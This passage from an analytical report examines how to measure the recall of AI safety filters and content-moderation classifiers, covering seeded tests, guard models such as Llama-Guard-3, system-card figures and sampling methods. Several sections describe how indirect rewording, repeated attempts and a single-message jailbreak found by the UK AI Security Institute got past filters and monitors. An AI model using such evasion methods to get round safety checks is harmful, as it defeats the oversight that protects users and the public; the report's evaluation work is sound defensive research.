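| Llama-Guard-3 | 83% | 35% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 91% | 69% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 89% | 73% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 78% | 39% | 63% | 55% |

Karne tested three filters that read the chatbot's own activations, and they did no better. They caught 66% to 71% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused, but 21% to 24% of those it answered.

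A test with directly worded seeds would therefore consist mostly of requests that the model refuses, and the recovery rate would mostly reflect those requests. Llama-Guard-3 flagged 77% of the direct requests overall but only 35% of the ones that Gemma would answer. An operator who relied on the overall figure would greatly overestimate how many dangerous requests the filter stops when it is the only protection.

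The filter and the model tended to fail on the same requests, so it would also be wrong to multiply their failure rates. Llama-Guard-3 missed 23% of the direct requests and Gemma answered 11%. If these failures were unrelated, about 16 of the 647 requests would have got past both. The actual number, calculated from Karne's figures, was about 46.

Adding a second filter has the same weakness. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. The best pair of filters missed 108 but raised the false positive rate from 1% to 1.8%. When its threshold was loosened to give the same false positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so the best pair caught only eight more.

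Karne argues that catching a request adds nothing if the model would have refused it, which is true if the filter's only job is to prevent harmful answers. But many operators also use flags to count harmful requests or to find accounts that keep sending them, and refused requests matter for both. Refusals can also change when the operator updates the model. Testers should therefore keep seeds that the model refuses but report them separately. To correct a count of harmful requests, the operator needs a combined recovery rate, with refused and answered requests weighted by their shares of real traffic, while estimating how many requests led to harmful answers requires the rate for answered requests alone.

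To sort the seeds this way, the tester runs each one through the model several times in a closed test environment with the filter switched off. Eight replies to each of 200 seeds would give 1,600 replies, which a language model can classify with some human checking. Finding enough seeds that the model will answer is harder. Gemma answered only 60 of Karne's 647 requests, or 9%, in their original wording. At that rate, the model would answer about 19 of 200 seeds. If the classifier caught 13 of those 19, the interval for its recall on those seeds would run from 46% to 85%. To obtain 200 answered seeds, the tester would need about 2,200 candidates.

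### Kinds of harm left out of training

A classifier may also do worse on kinds of harm that were absent from its training data. Sandoval and Topcu studied a similar problem by attaching a small model to Llama-Guard-3. The small model reads Llama-Guard-3's activations, estimates whether each verdict is wrong, and reverses those that probably are. They trained it without ten categories of harm, including fraud, disinformation and violence, then mixed each category into simulated traffic.

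The rate of missed harmful items ranged from 10.5% to 40.9% across categories. If each figure is a share of the harmful items injected, recall was about 90% in the best category and 59% in the worst.

When the system detected a change in traffic, the researchers labelled at least 300 recent items and retrained the added model. In 79 of 100 trials, this restored performance to within five percentage points of the original standard. Before retraining, median recall was 79% in those trials and 71% in the other 21. These figures cover ordinary traffic and the new category together, so recall on the new category alone may have been lower.

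More labels did not always help. In one disinformation trial, the researchers used all 3,720 labels available, and recall ended exactly where it began.

The experiment probably understates the problem of truly new harms. The ten categories were new to the added model, but Llama-Guard-3's own training data may well have included similar material. The researchers also had to know about a category to leave it out.

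A tester with seeds in ten categories can calculate the recovery rate from nine of them, see how well it predicts the rate in the tenth, and repeat this for each category. Suppose the average across all ten is 90%, but one category has a rate of 60%. The other nine average 93%, so a tester who relied on them would overestimate recall in that category by 33 points. These errors give a rough idea of how far off the estimate might be for a category that the seeds omit, though the error could be larger for a harm that nobody thought of than for any of the ten.

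### Users who keep trying

A recovery rate is an average over planted samples. Someone determined to get a harmful answer needs only one success, and the average is a poor guide to the chance that they will get it.

Two filters can each catch 90% of seeds but differ in how well they withstand repeated attempts. Suppose the first has a 90% chance of catching each attempt, independent of the request and of earlier attempts. Someone who tries ten times then has a 65% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and someone who tries twenty times has an 88% chance. If the second always catches the same 90% of requests and always misses the other 10%, the chance of success stays at 10% however often a request is repeated. Both filters would score about 90% on a test that sends each seed once. A tester can distinguish them by sending repeated and reworded versions of each seed and recording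 both the average catch rate and whether any version got through.

Real users can also change a request after a refusal. Karne's results give some idea of how much a single rewording can help. With blunt wording, between three and seven of the 647 requests got past each text classifier and received an answer from Gemma. With indirect wording, roughly 150 to 330 did, depending on the classifier. A language model did the rewriting without seeing any classifier's verdict, and a person who could see the filter's responses would probably do better.

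Operators learn about such people through red-teaming or through bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find ways past the filter. The results include figures such as how many people tried, for how long, and how many got through, but they don't measure native recall.

Suppose 100 experts spend 20 hours each and three get through. Each expert counts as one trial, however many prompts they sent, so the success rate is 3%, with an interval from 1% to 8.5%. That rate may not hold for later attackers, because if a successful expert publishes the method, people with no skill can copy it in less than 20 hours.

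Whether average recall is the right measure depends on the harm. For insults on a forum, the operator mainly cares how many get through in total, so average recall is the right measure as long as the planted samples are representative. For weapons, one success by a capable person could matter more than blocking thousands of requests from people who were only curious. A high catch rate on planted weapons samples is therefore little reassurance without evidence from people who tried hard to get past the filter.

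Monitoring can also become less sensitive when harmful traffic keeps changing. Sandoval and Topcu ran five simulations in which new categories of harm arrived one after another. After each successful repair, the monitor treated traffic containing the latest category as normal. Two simulations ended when a new category, fraud in one and material harm in the other, set off no alarm. In separate tests, both categories had set off the alarm every time they arrived in otherwise ordinary traffic. They point out that without an alarm, no labelling is prompted, so nobody could confirm that the new material was doing no damage.

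### When developers train on the seeds

Published seeds become less useful over time because developers train on them and users learn to avoid whatever gets blocked. The recovery rate can therefore rise from year to year while the filter catches a smaller share of real harmful inputs.

Replacing the published texts with new ones does not fully undo the effect of training. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests and tested it on the other 197, so no test request appeared in the training data in any wording. The results below are for the indirect test requests that Gemma answered, and for 24 outside collections that Qwen3Guard had not seen:

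| Training | Recall on the held-back requests | Average recall on outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, each in three wordings | 89% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 91% | 44% |

The last row is the most worrying for testers. An operator using new seeds written in the same way as the old ones would have seen recall rise from 24% to 91%, yet the retrained classifier was no better than before on harmful prompts from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise this style of indirect request, and the extra harmless prompts had apparently taught it to ignore other styles. The middle row shows that retraining can bring a real improvement, but the gain was 65 points on the held-back requests and only 11 on the outside collections.

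Keeping half of the seeds secret would expose a classifier that had memorised the published half. It would not have caught this problem, because Karne's test requests were already secret in that sense. To find it, a tester needs new seeds that also come from different writers or a different source.

### Low recovery rates on easy seeds

A low recovery rate on unrealistic seeds is still informative if the seeds are easier to catch than native positives, because the rate then sets an upper limit on native recall. Suppose a classifier catches 80 of 200 easy seeds. The interval for the recovery rate is 33% to 47%, so native recall is probably below 47%, and 900 confirmed catches would mean there were probably at least 1,900 harmful inputs. A high recovery rate sets no useful limit, because a classifier that catches 98% of easy seeds could have a native recall of 90% or 20%.

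This reasoning holds only if the seeds are easier for the classifier being tested, and a person's impression is not enough to establish that. Maiorano's first rules missed every plain request but might have caught real attacks that used familiar tricks, so their score of zero did not set an upper limit on native recall. Planting each request in several wordings provides a partial check. If the classifier catches the blunt version far more often than the indirect one, as all four of Karne's text classifiers did, blunt seeds are probably among the easier ones for it.

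A low catch rate on planted samples is worth acting on even if that check is inconclusive. Anyone can send a plainly worded harmful request, and an operator whose filter misses most of them has an obvious fault to fix before paying experts to look for subtle ones.

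## What have seeded tests of deployed AI filters reported?

OpenAI has published recall figures of 78% to 96% for its filters against biological and cyber threats. It measured recall on test sets, with many items chosen for their difficulty, rather than by planting seeds in live traffic. Outside testers have sent harmful requests to complete systems, but they rarely know how many requests the operator's filter flags in real traffic. These results show weaknesses in particular filters, but none measures native recall.

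### OpenAI's two-stage filters

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes safety tests of a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. A two-stage filter screens all of the agent's traffic for help with biological weapons. First, a fast topic classifier flags anything about biology. Then a reasoning monitor, which is a slower language model, decides whether the flagged content is dangerous enough to block. OpenAI built a filter with the same design to guard against cyberattacks in GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026.

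| Stage | Test items | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology topic classifier | Resemble production traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology reasoning monitor | Chosen to be hard | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Cyber topic classifier | Resemble production traffic | Over 90% | Not given |
| Cyber reasoning monitor, user prompts | Chosen to be hard | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Cyber reasoning monitor, model replies | Chosen to be hard | 88.8% | 24.1% |

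Neither card gives the number of test items, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals. The cards also omit the false positive rates and the thresholds of the reasoning monitors. They give a "system reliability" above 99.9% for every stage but don't define it. It is presumably the share of the time that the software works, rather than recall.

The figures for the topic classifiers don't measure how well they detect harm, since most questions about biology are harmless. They also partly reflect OpenAI's choice of thresholds, which it set to give a recall of at least 95% for biology and 90% for cybersecurity. If OpenAI measured recall on the same items it used to choose the thresholds, the results are probably slightly too high.

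The labels for these items were "synthetic," so another model presumably assigned them. That model may miss the same items as the classifier. Suppose 1,000 items are about biology and the labelling model identifies 900 of them. If the classifier catches 864 of those 900 but only 30 of the other 100, the measured recall is 96% and the true recall is 89%.

Recall and precision together reveal how many false alarms there were for each harmful item:

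false alarms / harmful items = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For every 100 harmful items in the test, the biology monitor made 84 correct flags and 46 false ones (0.838 × 0.353 / 0.647 = 0.46 false flags per harmful item). The cyber monitor made 132 false flags per 100 harmful prompts and 280 per 100 harmful replies. Calculating a false positive rate also requires the number of harmless items. If the biology test had 100 harmless items for every 100 harmful ones, the rate was 46%, but if it had 900, the rate was 5%. Neither rate would be suitable for correcting a count from ordinary traffic, because borderline items set off more false alarms than ordinary questions do.

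### Tests built from old misses

OpenAI says the tests of its reasoning monitors included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. They also included cases close to the line between high-risk and low-risk uses of the same knowledge. Subject experts labelled every item by hand.

OpenAI selected the jailbreaks that the earlier monitor had missed, so that monitor's recall on them was zero. A higher recall for the new monitor shows some progress in fixing known faults, but part of the gain may be chance. For example, a monitor whose verdicts vary between runs might catch a certain type of jailbreak six times out of ten. If a tester collects only the misses and runs them again, the same monitor will catch about 60% of them.

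Overall recall also depends on the mix of items, and the cards do not report recall for each kind. If the harmful biology items were half old jailbreaks and half borderline cases, an overall recall of about 84% could mean that the monitor caught 95% of the jailbreaks and 73% of the borderline cases, or the reverse. Missing more jailbreaks would worry an operator more, because people who use them are deliberately trying to get past the filter.

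Most native positives are probably easier to catch than these items, so native recall may be higher than 83.8%. If it is, a count corrected with that figure would be too high. But native recall could also be lower, since the monitor may do worse on kinds of request that nobody thought to test.

Red-teamers found many such gaps in the cyber monitor. In 2,151 hours they submitted 279 reports of harmful content getting past it, and experts confirmed 132. Recall can't be calculated from these figures because OpenAI does not report how many harmful items the red-teamers tried. If they tried 264, the monitor caught half, and if they tried 13,200, it caught 99%. OpenAI also changed the monitor's settings several times during the testing, so the 132 misses don't all belong to one version. OpenAI now uses these misses as a test set, and future recall figures on that set will have the same problem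 as those for old jailbreaks.

Anthropic's test of its nuclear classifier had the opposite weakness, because its synthetic prompts tended to be clear-cut. If half of the roughly 300 prompts were harmful, the confidence interval for the reported 94.8% recall would be 90% to 97%. A reader can't rank the Anthropic and OpenAI filters by these percentages, because Anthropic tested mainly clear cases and OpenAI mainly hard ones. For Anthropic's broader weapons filters, Cunningham and colleagues reported flag rates and red-teaming results, which don't allow a comparison of recall either.

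### How much the two stages catch together

A harmful item reaches the reasoning monitor only if the topic classifier passes it on. If the classifier passes on 96% of harmful biology items, and the monitor would catch 83.8% if it received all of them, the two together catch between 79.8% and 83.8%. The combined rate is 79.8% if the two never miss the same item, and 83.8% if the monitor would also have missed every item the classifier fails to pass on.

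The 96% figure, however, is for biology content in general. Someone who disguises a request about a pathogen as a question about brewing beer hides what the topic classifier looks for. If the classifier passes only 80% of disguised requests to the monitor, and the monitor's recall is still 83.8%, the whole filter catches between 63.8% and 80% of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) avoids this difficulty by reporting results for the two stages together. The test items for this later model also come from more varied sources. They include borderline or possibly high-risk cases from production traffic, conversations the company's investigators found, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in production. Subject experts and employees checked them.

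This is a better test, but it still does not measure native recall. OpenAI chose the production cases for their difficulty, and an investigator can contribute only conversations that someone has already noticed. As in the CASCADE audit, the result also depends on how many items come from each source.

### Figures that readers could mistake for filter recall

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a similar two-stage cyber filter but gives no recall figure, test set or threshold for it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the safety work on GPT-6 Astra, gives no recall figure for any filter.

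OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports how often models refuse requests, not how often a filter catches them. Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may exaggerate the improvement. In a separate account of its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI explains that it expected low scores from earlier models because the prompts were designed to get past them, and the 59% may come from such prompts.

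In the same jailbreak tests, OpenAI used one set of attacking models to produce training data and a different attacking model to write half of the test prompts. This separation would be useful in tests of filters, because a system that does well only on prompts from the attackers it was trained on has probably learned their style.

OpenAI also says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Recall could have risen tenfold only if it had been 10% or lower. If the old filter caught 78% of harmful prompts, a perfect one would increase the number of correct blocks by only 28%. The rest of a tenfold increase would have to come from more harmful traffic, more false alarms or a broader definition of harm. OpenAI describes the new safeguards as more conservative and acknowledges that they can hinder harmless users,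 so a broader definition and more false alarms probably explain much of the increase.

### Synthetic and production test items

OpenAI's tests of its models' own replies provide some evidence on whether invented items are easier than real ones. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company tested cyber safety on prompts taken from production and on synthetic prompts meant to cover rare situations. The table, calculated from figures reported by OpenAI, shows the share of replies that broke its policy:

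| Model | Production prompts | Synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 13.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 2.2% | 1.3% |

All three models failed more often on the production prompts than on the synthetic ones. The failure rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking was almost five times as high on production prompts, so testing it only on synthetic prompts would have greatly underestimated its failures. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the rate was less than twice as high, so a tester could not have used the ratio from one model to adjust the synthetic result for the other.

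Prompts written by experts can be harder than production prompts. In tests of ChatGPT agent, the model gave unsafe replies to 12.1% of prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and to 3.1% of a selection of borderline and high-risk prompts resembling production traffic. Unlike most users, the red-teamers were trying to make the model fail.

These results are for models rather than filters, and OpenAI selected difficult prompts from production, so they do not show how often failures happen in ordinary use. They agree with the CASCADE audit, where the filter caught synthetic attacks more often than original ones.

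### Two days of red-team traffic

The system card for ChatGPT agent also reports something close to a seeded test of a working system. During pre-release red-teaming, OpenAI ran two days of the testers' traffic through its process for finding and banning dangerous accounts. The process queued every red-teamer active on those days for human review, and staff then banned the accounts. This tested the automated checks, the queue and the reviewers together, which replaying stored items through a classifier cannot do.

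The card does not report how many accounts were active or whether the reviewers knew that the accounts belonged to testers. One of the red-teaming campaigns had 16 participants. If each had one active account and the process caught all 16, the interval for its recall would be 81% to 100%.

Recall for accounts can be much higher than recall for messages. If a filter catches 30% of harmful messages, each independently of the others, someone who sends 20 of them has a 99.9% chance of being flagged at least once. Red-teamers may spend hours trying to get dangerous answers, so their accounts are easier to find than those of users who ask once or twice. An operator could use seeded accounts to correct a count of offending accounts, but only if the seeded accounts sent about as many harmful messages as real offenders do.

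### Outside tests of chatbots

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards switched on. The test, called BioTIER, contains requests that a system should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. According to OpenAI, the results were:

| System | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

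Out of 1,000 such harmful requests, Astra would let through 171 and Sol 338. Out of 1,000 harmless ones, Astra would wrongly refuse 47 and Sol 10. The harmless requests serve as blanks, and they suggest that part of Astra's higher recall may come from refusing more often in general. The card doesn't include the number of requests. The interval for Astra's 82.9% would be about 74% to 89% with 100 harmful requests, and 80% to 85% with 1,000.

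The result is much lower than in OpenAI's tests, where Astra, without the filters, gave safe replies to 99.8% of severe biology prompts and 97.0% of prompts about dual-use work (legitimate research that could also help someone make a weapon). The tests use different prompts and score replies differently. OpenAI can count a reply as safe if it avoids dangerous detail, whereas SecureBio's BioTIER counts a refusal only if the system blocks the request or gives no substantive answer. A general explanation of how a virus spreads might therefore pass OpenAI's test and fail BioTIER. Some of the gap may reflect disagreement about what the system should refuse, and SecureBio has noted that the answers it counts as failures can vary in how dangerous they are.

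BioTIER counts refusals by the model together with blocks by the filter, so its result is unsuitable for correcting a count of the filter's flags.

Other outside testers search for an attack that gets past the filter instead of measuring its average performance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent about ten hours attacking GPT-5.3-Codex with its reasoning monitor set to block harmful content. It found a single-message jailbreak that, with up to 200 tries per request, worked on 77.8% of the requests in a set supplied by OpenAI. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was about 0.75%, so a system can stop more than 99% of attempts and still let a persistent attacker succeed on most requests.

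### Submitting forbidden advertisements

Campaign groups such as Global Witness and Ekō have tested social media platforms by submitting advertisements that plainly break the platforms' rules. They record which ads the platform accepts, then withdraw them before anyone can see them. The method suits advertisements because platforms usually review them before publication. Ordinary posts often appear at once, so a similar test would expose users to the harmful material.

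Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group submits 20 advertisements calling for violence against a minority and the platform accepts 14. The platform caught 30%, with an interval from 15% to 52%. Even the upper end is very poor for advertisements that any reader would recognise as violations. The precision of the result depends on the number of seeds, not the volume of traffic, so it doesn't matter that 20 is a tiny fraction of the advertisements the platform reviews. The interval should be wider if the 20 are translations of the same few texts.

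A better objection would be that the platform keeps checking advertisements after it accepts them. If later checks would remove half of the 14 accepted advertisements, the platform's full process catches 13 of the 20, or 65%. A group that withdraws its advertisements early cannot measure the effect of those checks. But the first stage still failed to catch the 14, and people could see them before any later removal.

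Rejections can be misleading too. Some platforms require advertisers on political subjects to verify their identity, so a platform might reject an advertisement from a new account without recognising its call to violence. If it rejected 6 of the 20 violent advertisements and 5 of 20 harmless ones on the same subject from the same account, it may have recognised hardly any of the violence. Outside groups could detect this by submitting harmless advertisements as well and recording the platform's reason for each rejection.

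Outside groups can seldom estimate a corrected total because they lack a matching count of confirmed catches. Suppose the platform's public report lists 900,000 removals for hate speech. Dividing by 0.3 gives 3 million, but the 30% catch rate applies only to the first review of advertisements. Most of the removals may be of ordinary posts, and some may follow user complaints. The group would need a count of the real advertisements the same review correctly rejected for the same kind of violation, and evidence that its test advertisements were about as easy to catch as real violating ones.

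### What each report supports

| Report and test | Result | What a reader can conclude about native recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, topic classifier | 96.0% recall | Nothing direct, because the target was biology and not harm |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, reasoning monitor | 83.8% recall | Probably higher on easy requests, but with no guaranteed minimum |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, red-team accounts | All active accounts caught | Persistent accounts are likely to be found, while recall for single messages is unknown |
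| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, reasoning monitor | 77.8% recall on prompts, 88.8% on replies | The monitor misses some hard cases, and their share of real traffic is unknown |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, red-teaming | 132 confirmed misses | Recall is below 100%, but the number of attempts is missing |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking, cyber filter | No recall figure | Nothing |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, cyber safeguards | About ten times more blocks | Nothing without the number of harmful inputs and false alarms |
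| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks | 91.5% refused | Nothing about the filter, because the model made the refusals |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, misuse filter | Both stages scored together | How the whole filter handles a chosen mix of hard cases |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio's test | 82.9% refused | The system answers some requests that outside experts would refuse, but the filter's own share of the refusals is unknown |
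| Anthropic, nuclear classifier | 94.8% detected | It recognises clear synthetic cases, and may do worse on real ones |

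## How can misses be measured without seeds, and how do the methods combine?

To measure native recall, an operator has to look for misses among the inputs the classifier let through. Random sampling is slow when misses are rare, but the operator can sample more heavily where misses are likely and still get an unbiased estimate. A second detector can also give some idea of what the first one misses. If harm is common enough, these methods can show how far the seed recovery rate is from native recall, and the operator can then use seeds to track changes.

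### Dividing the unflagged stream by score

In stratified sampling, the operator sorts the unflagged inputs into groups, or strata, by how suspicious they look to a classifier. Reviewers label a random sample from each group, taking a larger share of the suspicious ones. If *N₁* is the number of inputs in the first group and *p₁* the share of its sample that is harmful, then

estimated misses = *N₁* × *p₁* + *N₂* × *p₂* + …

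recall = confirmed catches / (confirmed catches + estimated misses)

Suppose a platform screens 1,000,000 messages a month and flags 8,000, of which reviewers confirm 7,200 as harmful. They then label 5,000 of the other 992,000:

| Score | Messages | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 12,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 1,800 |
| Middling | 80,000 | 1,500 | 12 | 640 |
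| Low | 900,000 | 2,500 | 1 | 360 |
| Total | 992,000 | 5,000 | 163 | 2,800 |

Recall is 7,200 / 10,000 = 72%, with a rough 95% interval from 66% to 79%. At thirty seconds a message, the labelling takes about 42 hours. A plain random sample would need about 15,000 labels for the same precision.

The score only determines which items people review, and the reviewers decide what is harmful. Inaccurate scores therefore make the method less efficient but do not bias the estimate. Skipping the low-scoring group would bias it by leaving out every miss in that group.

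The low-scoring group is also the weakest part of the calculation. Its estimate of 360 misses is based on a single message, and the exact interval for that group runs from about 10 to 2,000. At 2,000 misses, recall would be 62%, below the bottom of the rough interval. The most worrying misses, such as well-disguised requests, may be in this group because the classifier was confident that they were harmless.

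A fixed number of labels gives the most precise estimate when each group's share is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. In the example, the low-scoring group would get about 3,000 of the 5,000 labels because it is so large. The standard deviations are unknown at first, so Wei and colleagues recommend estimating them by labelling a small pilot sample from each group. They add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot, so that a group with no harmful items in its pilot can still get more labels.

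### Savings on news comments and Reddit

Wei and colleagues tested the method on CivilComments, a collection of news-site comments. Their ten-keyword filter had caught only a third of the toxic comments, and 4.1% of the comments it let through were toxic. Estimating that share to within 20% of its value, which puts recall between 29% and 38%, took 2,247 labels on comments chosen at random from those the filter let through. Dividing these comments into eight equal-sized groups by the scores of RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to recognise toxicity, reduced this to about 940. With scores from a much simpler model that looked only at individual words, it took about 1,240.

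These savings don't count the labels needed to train the scoring model. The researchers had set aside 100,000 already labeled comments for training, and a platform without such labels would have to collect them.

Their Reddit study is closer to real conditions, because they trained the scoring model on comments from one forum and used it on six others. They looked for personal attacks among visible comments, labelling 50 comments in each of eight groups per forum:

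| Forum | Attacks among visible comments | Random labels needed | Stratified labels needed | Saving | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 1,401 | 1,033 | 26% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 2,142 | 1,425 | 33% | 13% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 2,567 | 1,488 | 42% | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 3,556 | 2,477 | 30% | 41% |
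| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7,591 | 5,027 | 33% | 84% |

The recall figures are upper limits because the researchers could not see the removed comments and counted every removal as a correctly identified attack. Moderators of r/legaladvice also remove many comments for being off topic. If only a tenth of their removals were attacks, recall there would be about a third instead of 84%. The removals include decisions by human moderators, so the figures do not measure automated filters alone.

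Other kinds of targeted labelling can also help. *Classifier performance estimation with unbalanced, partially labeled data* (2018) considers operators who investigate only the items that score above a threshold and so never see their misses. In its simulations, labelling outliers gave better estimates than labelling random items.

### Recall figures required by the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act, which prompted this work, requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, and very large ones must break the figures down by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a standard reporting template, which has applied since July 2025. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the template requires accuracy, precision and recall, along with the method used to calculate them, but does not specify what platforms should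 calculate "accuracy" from.

The first standardised reports cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined those of eight large platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Overall recall figures ranged from 0.15% for user content to 99.96% for advertisements, both on YouTube.

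A reader can check what kind of test lies behind such figures. If a platform calculated all three on the same items, the share of those items that broke the rules was

(1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The last column of this table applies the formula to some of the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
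|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |

Violations cannot make up three-quarters of all posts on X or 96% of those on TikTok, so both platforms presumably measured recall on content that had already been flagged, such as posts sent for review. Their figures are therefore little evidence of how many violations they miss in the unflagged stream. Snapchat's figures cannot all describe one set of items. Its precision and recall imply 5 misses and about 6 false alarms for every 95 correct catches, so accuracy would be at least 95 / 106, or about 90%. Snapchat may have averaged results from different groups.

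The shares implied for Facebook and YouTube are possible for ordinary traffic. This doesn't prove that either platform drew a random sample, and YouTube's recall is so low that it may have counted something unusual. But a platform that honestly searches its ordinary traffic for misses can report much lower recall than one that tests itself on suspicious content. Wei and colleagues warned in 2024 that the law left the choice of test content open. They suggested using either all visible content or only content that users had reported, which could give very different results.

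Confirmed user reports set an upper limit on recall, so they can show that a published figure is too high. If a platform claims 95% recall after a million correct removals but later confirms 140,000 misses, its recall was at most 88%. The million must include correct removals by every system the platform uses, or the calculated limit will be too low.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Dobi and colleagues describe a continuous version of targeted sampling, which Pinterest uses to estimate the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. Every day, Pinterest draws a sample in which a post's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant added to the score gives even posts with the lowest scores some chance of selection. Pinterest then divides each selected post's views by its chance of selection to correct for oversampling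 risky posts.

Suppose 2% of views go to posts with a risk score of 0.5 and 98% to posts with a score of 0.01. Sampling by views times score gives about 505 of the first kind and 495 of the second in every 1,000. Reviewers find 50 violations among the high-scoring posts and one among the low-scoring posts. The raw share, 5.1%, is far too high. The chance of selection was proportional to views times score, so each high-scoring post has a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2 and each low-scoring one a weight of 1 / 0.01 = 100. The estimate is

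(50 × 2 + 1 × 100) / (505 × 2 + 495 × 100) = 200 / 50,510 ≈ 0.4%

The single low-scoring violation counts as much as the other 50 together. Weighting removes the bias, but one or two unexpected finds can still change the estimate a lot.

In three policy areas at Pinterest, using risk scores to select posts produced 6 to 11 times as many violations per sample as selecting by views alone. In simulations, a badly outdated risk score made the interval 63% wider but added almost no bias. Relying too heavily on the score was worse. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the result.

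The method requires every post's chance of selection to be known and greater than zero. If moderators only review posts above a threshold, weighting cannot account for the violations below it. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) found in simulations that targeted sampling could greatly reduce random error but could introduce substantial bias when classifier error rates or thresholds were poorly matched to the true prevalence.

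Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, which costs less than a tenth as much as using people. Before using the model for a policy, the company compares the model's estimates with the majority vote of three human reviewers. People then check a random part of each day's sample.

This check has to use the same sampling design because the model's mistakes may be concentrated in certain posts. Suppose a tenth of harmless posts receive 90% of the views, and the model wrongly labels 0.2% of these popular posts but only 0.05% of the others. A random sample of posts would give a false positive rate of 0.065%, but the rate weighted by views is 0.185%. If the model's raw estimate is that 0.285% of views are in violation, and it misses nothing, subtracting the view-weighted rate gives the correct figure of 0.10%. Subtracting the unweighted rate would give about 0.22%.

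Pinterest's figure measures exposure to harm, not recall. A post blocked before anyone sees it has no views, so it isn't counted. The figure can therefore fall because the filter improves or because users post fewer violations. To estimate recall, an operator would sample posts or messages instead of views and combine the estimated misses with the confirmed catches.

### A language model as the reference

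Some operators have compared a classifier with a language model's judgments instead of human labels. In an early example, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used Clio, an Anthropic system that sorts conversations into clusters by topic. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score a random sample of consumer conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and treated these scores as correct. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged.

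The correlation across clusters was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This does not mean that recall was 71%, because a classifier that caught exactly half of the concerning conversations in every cluster could have a correlation close to 1.

The disagreements were more useful. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an "uncensored" novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These shares don't measure recall either, because some conversations in each cluster may have been harmless. But an operator can use the disagreements to decide where to send human reviewers and to get ideas for kinds of seed that a tester might not have thought of.

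The comparison can't reveal harm that both the model and the classifiers overlook. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio finds patterns across many conversations and is unsuited to rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They excluded business customers from the published results, so any misses among those customers would not have appeared.

### Two detectors and their overlap

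Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags. According to Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count fish entering a Danish fjord, and Lincoln invented it independently in 1930 for waterfowl. With *n₁* items in the first search, *n₂* in the second and some in both,

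total = *n₁* × *n₂* / overlap

Suppose a filter correctly flags 900 harmful messages. A second classifier, run on the same traffic, correctly flags 600, and the filter caught 540 of those, or 90%. The estimated total number of harmful messages is therefore 900 / 0.9 = 1,000.

The second search must cover messages the filter blocked as well as those it let through. If the filter blocks messages before delivery, user reports won't work as the second search, because nobody can report a message they never received. The overlap would be zero however many harmful messages there were.

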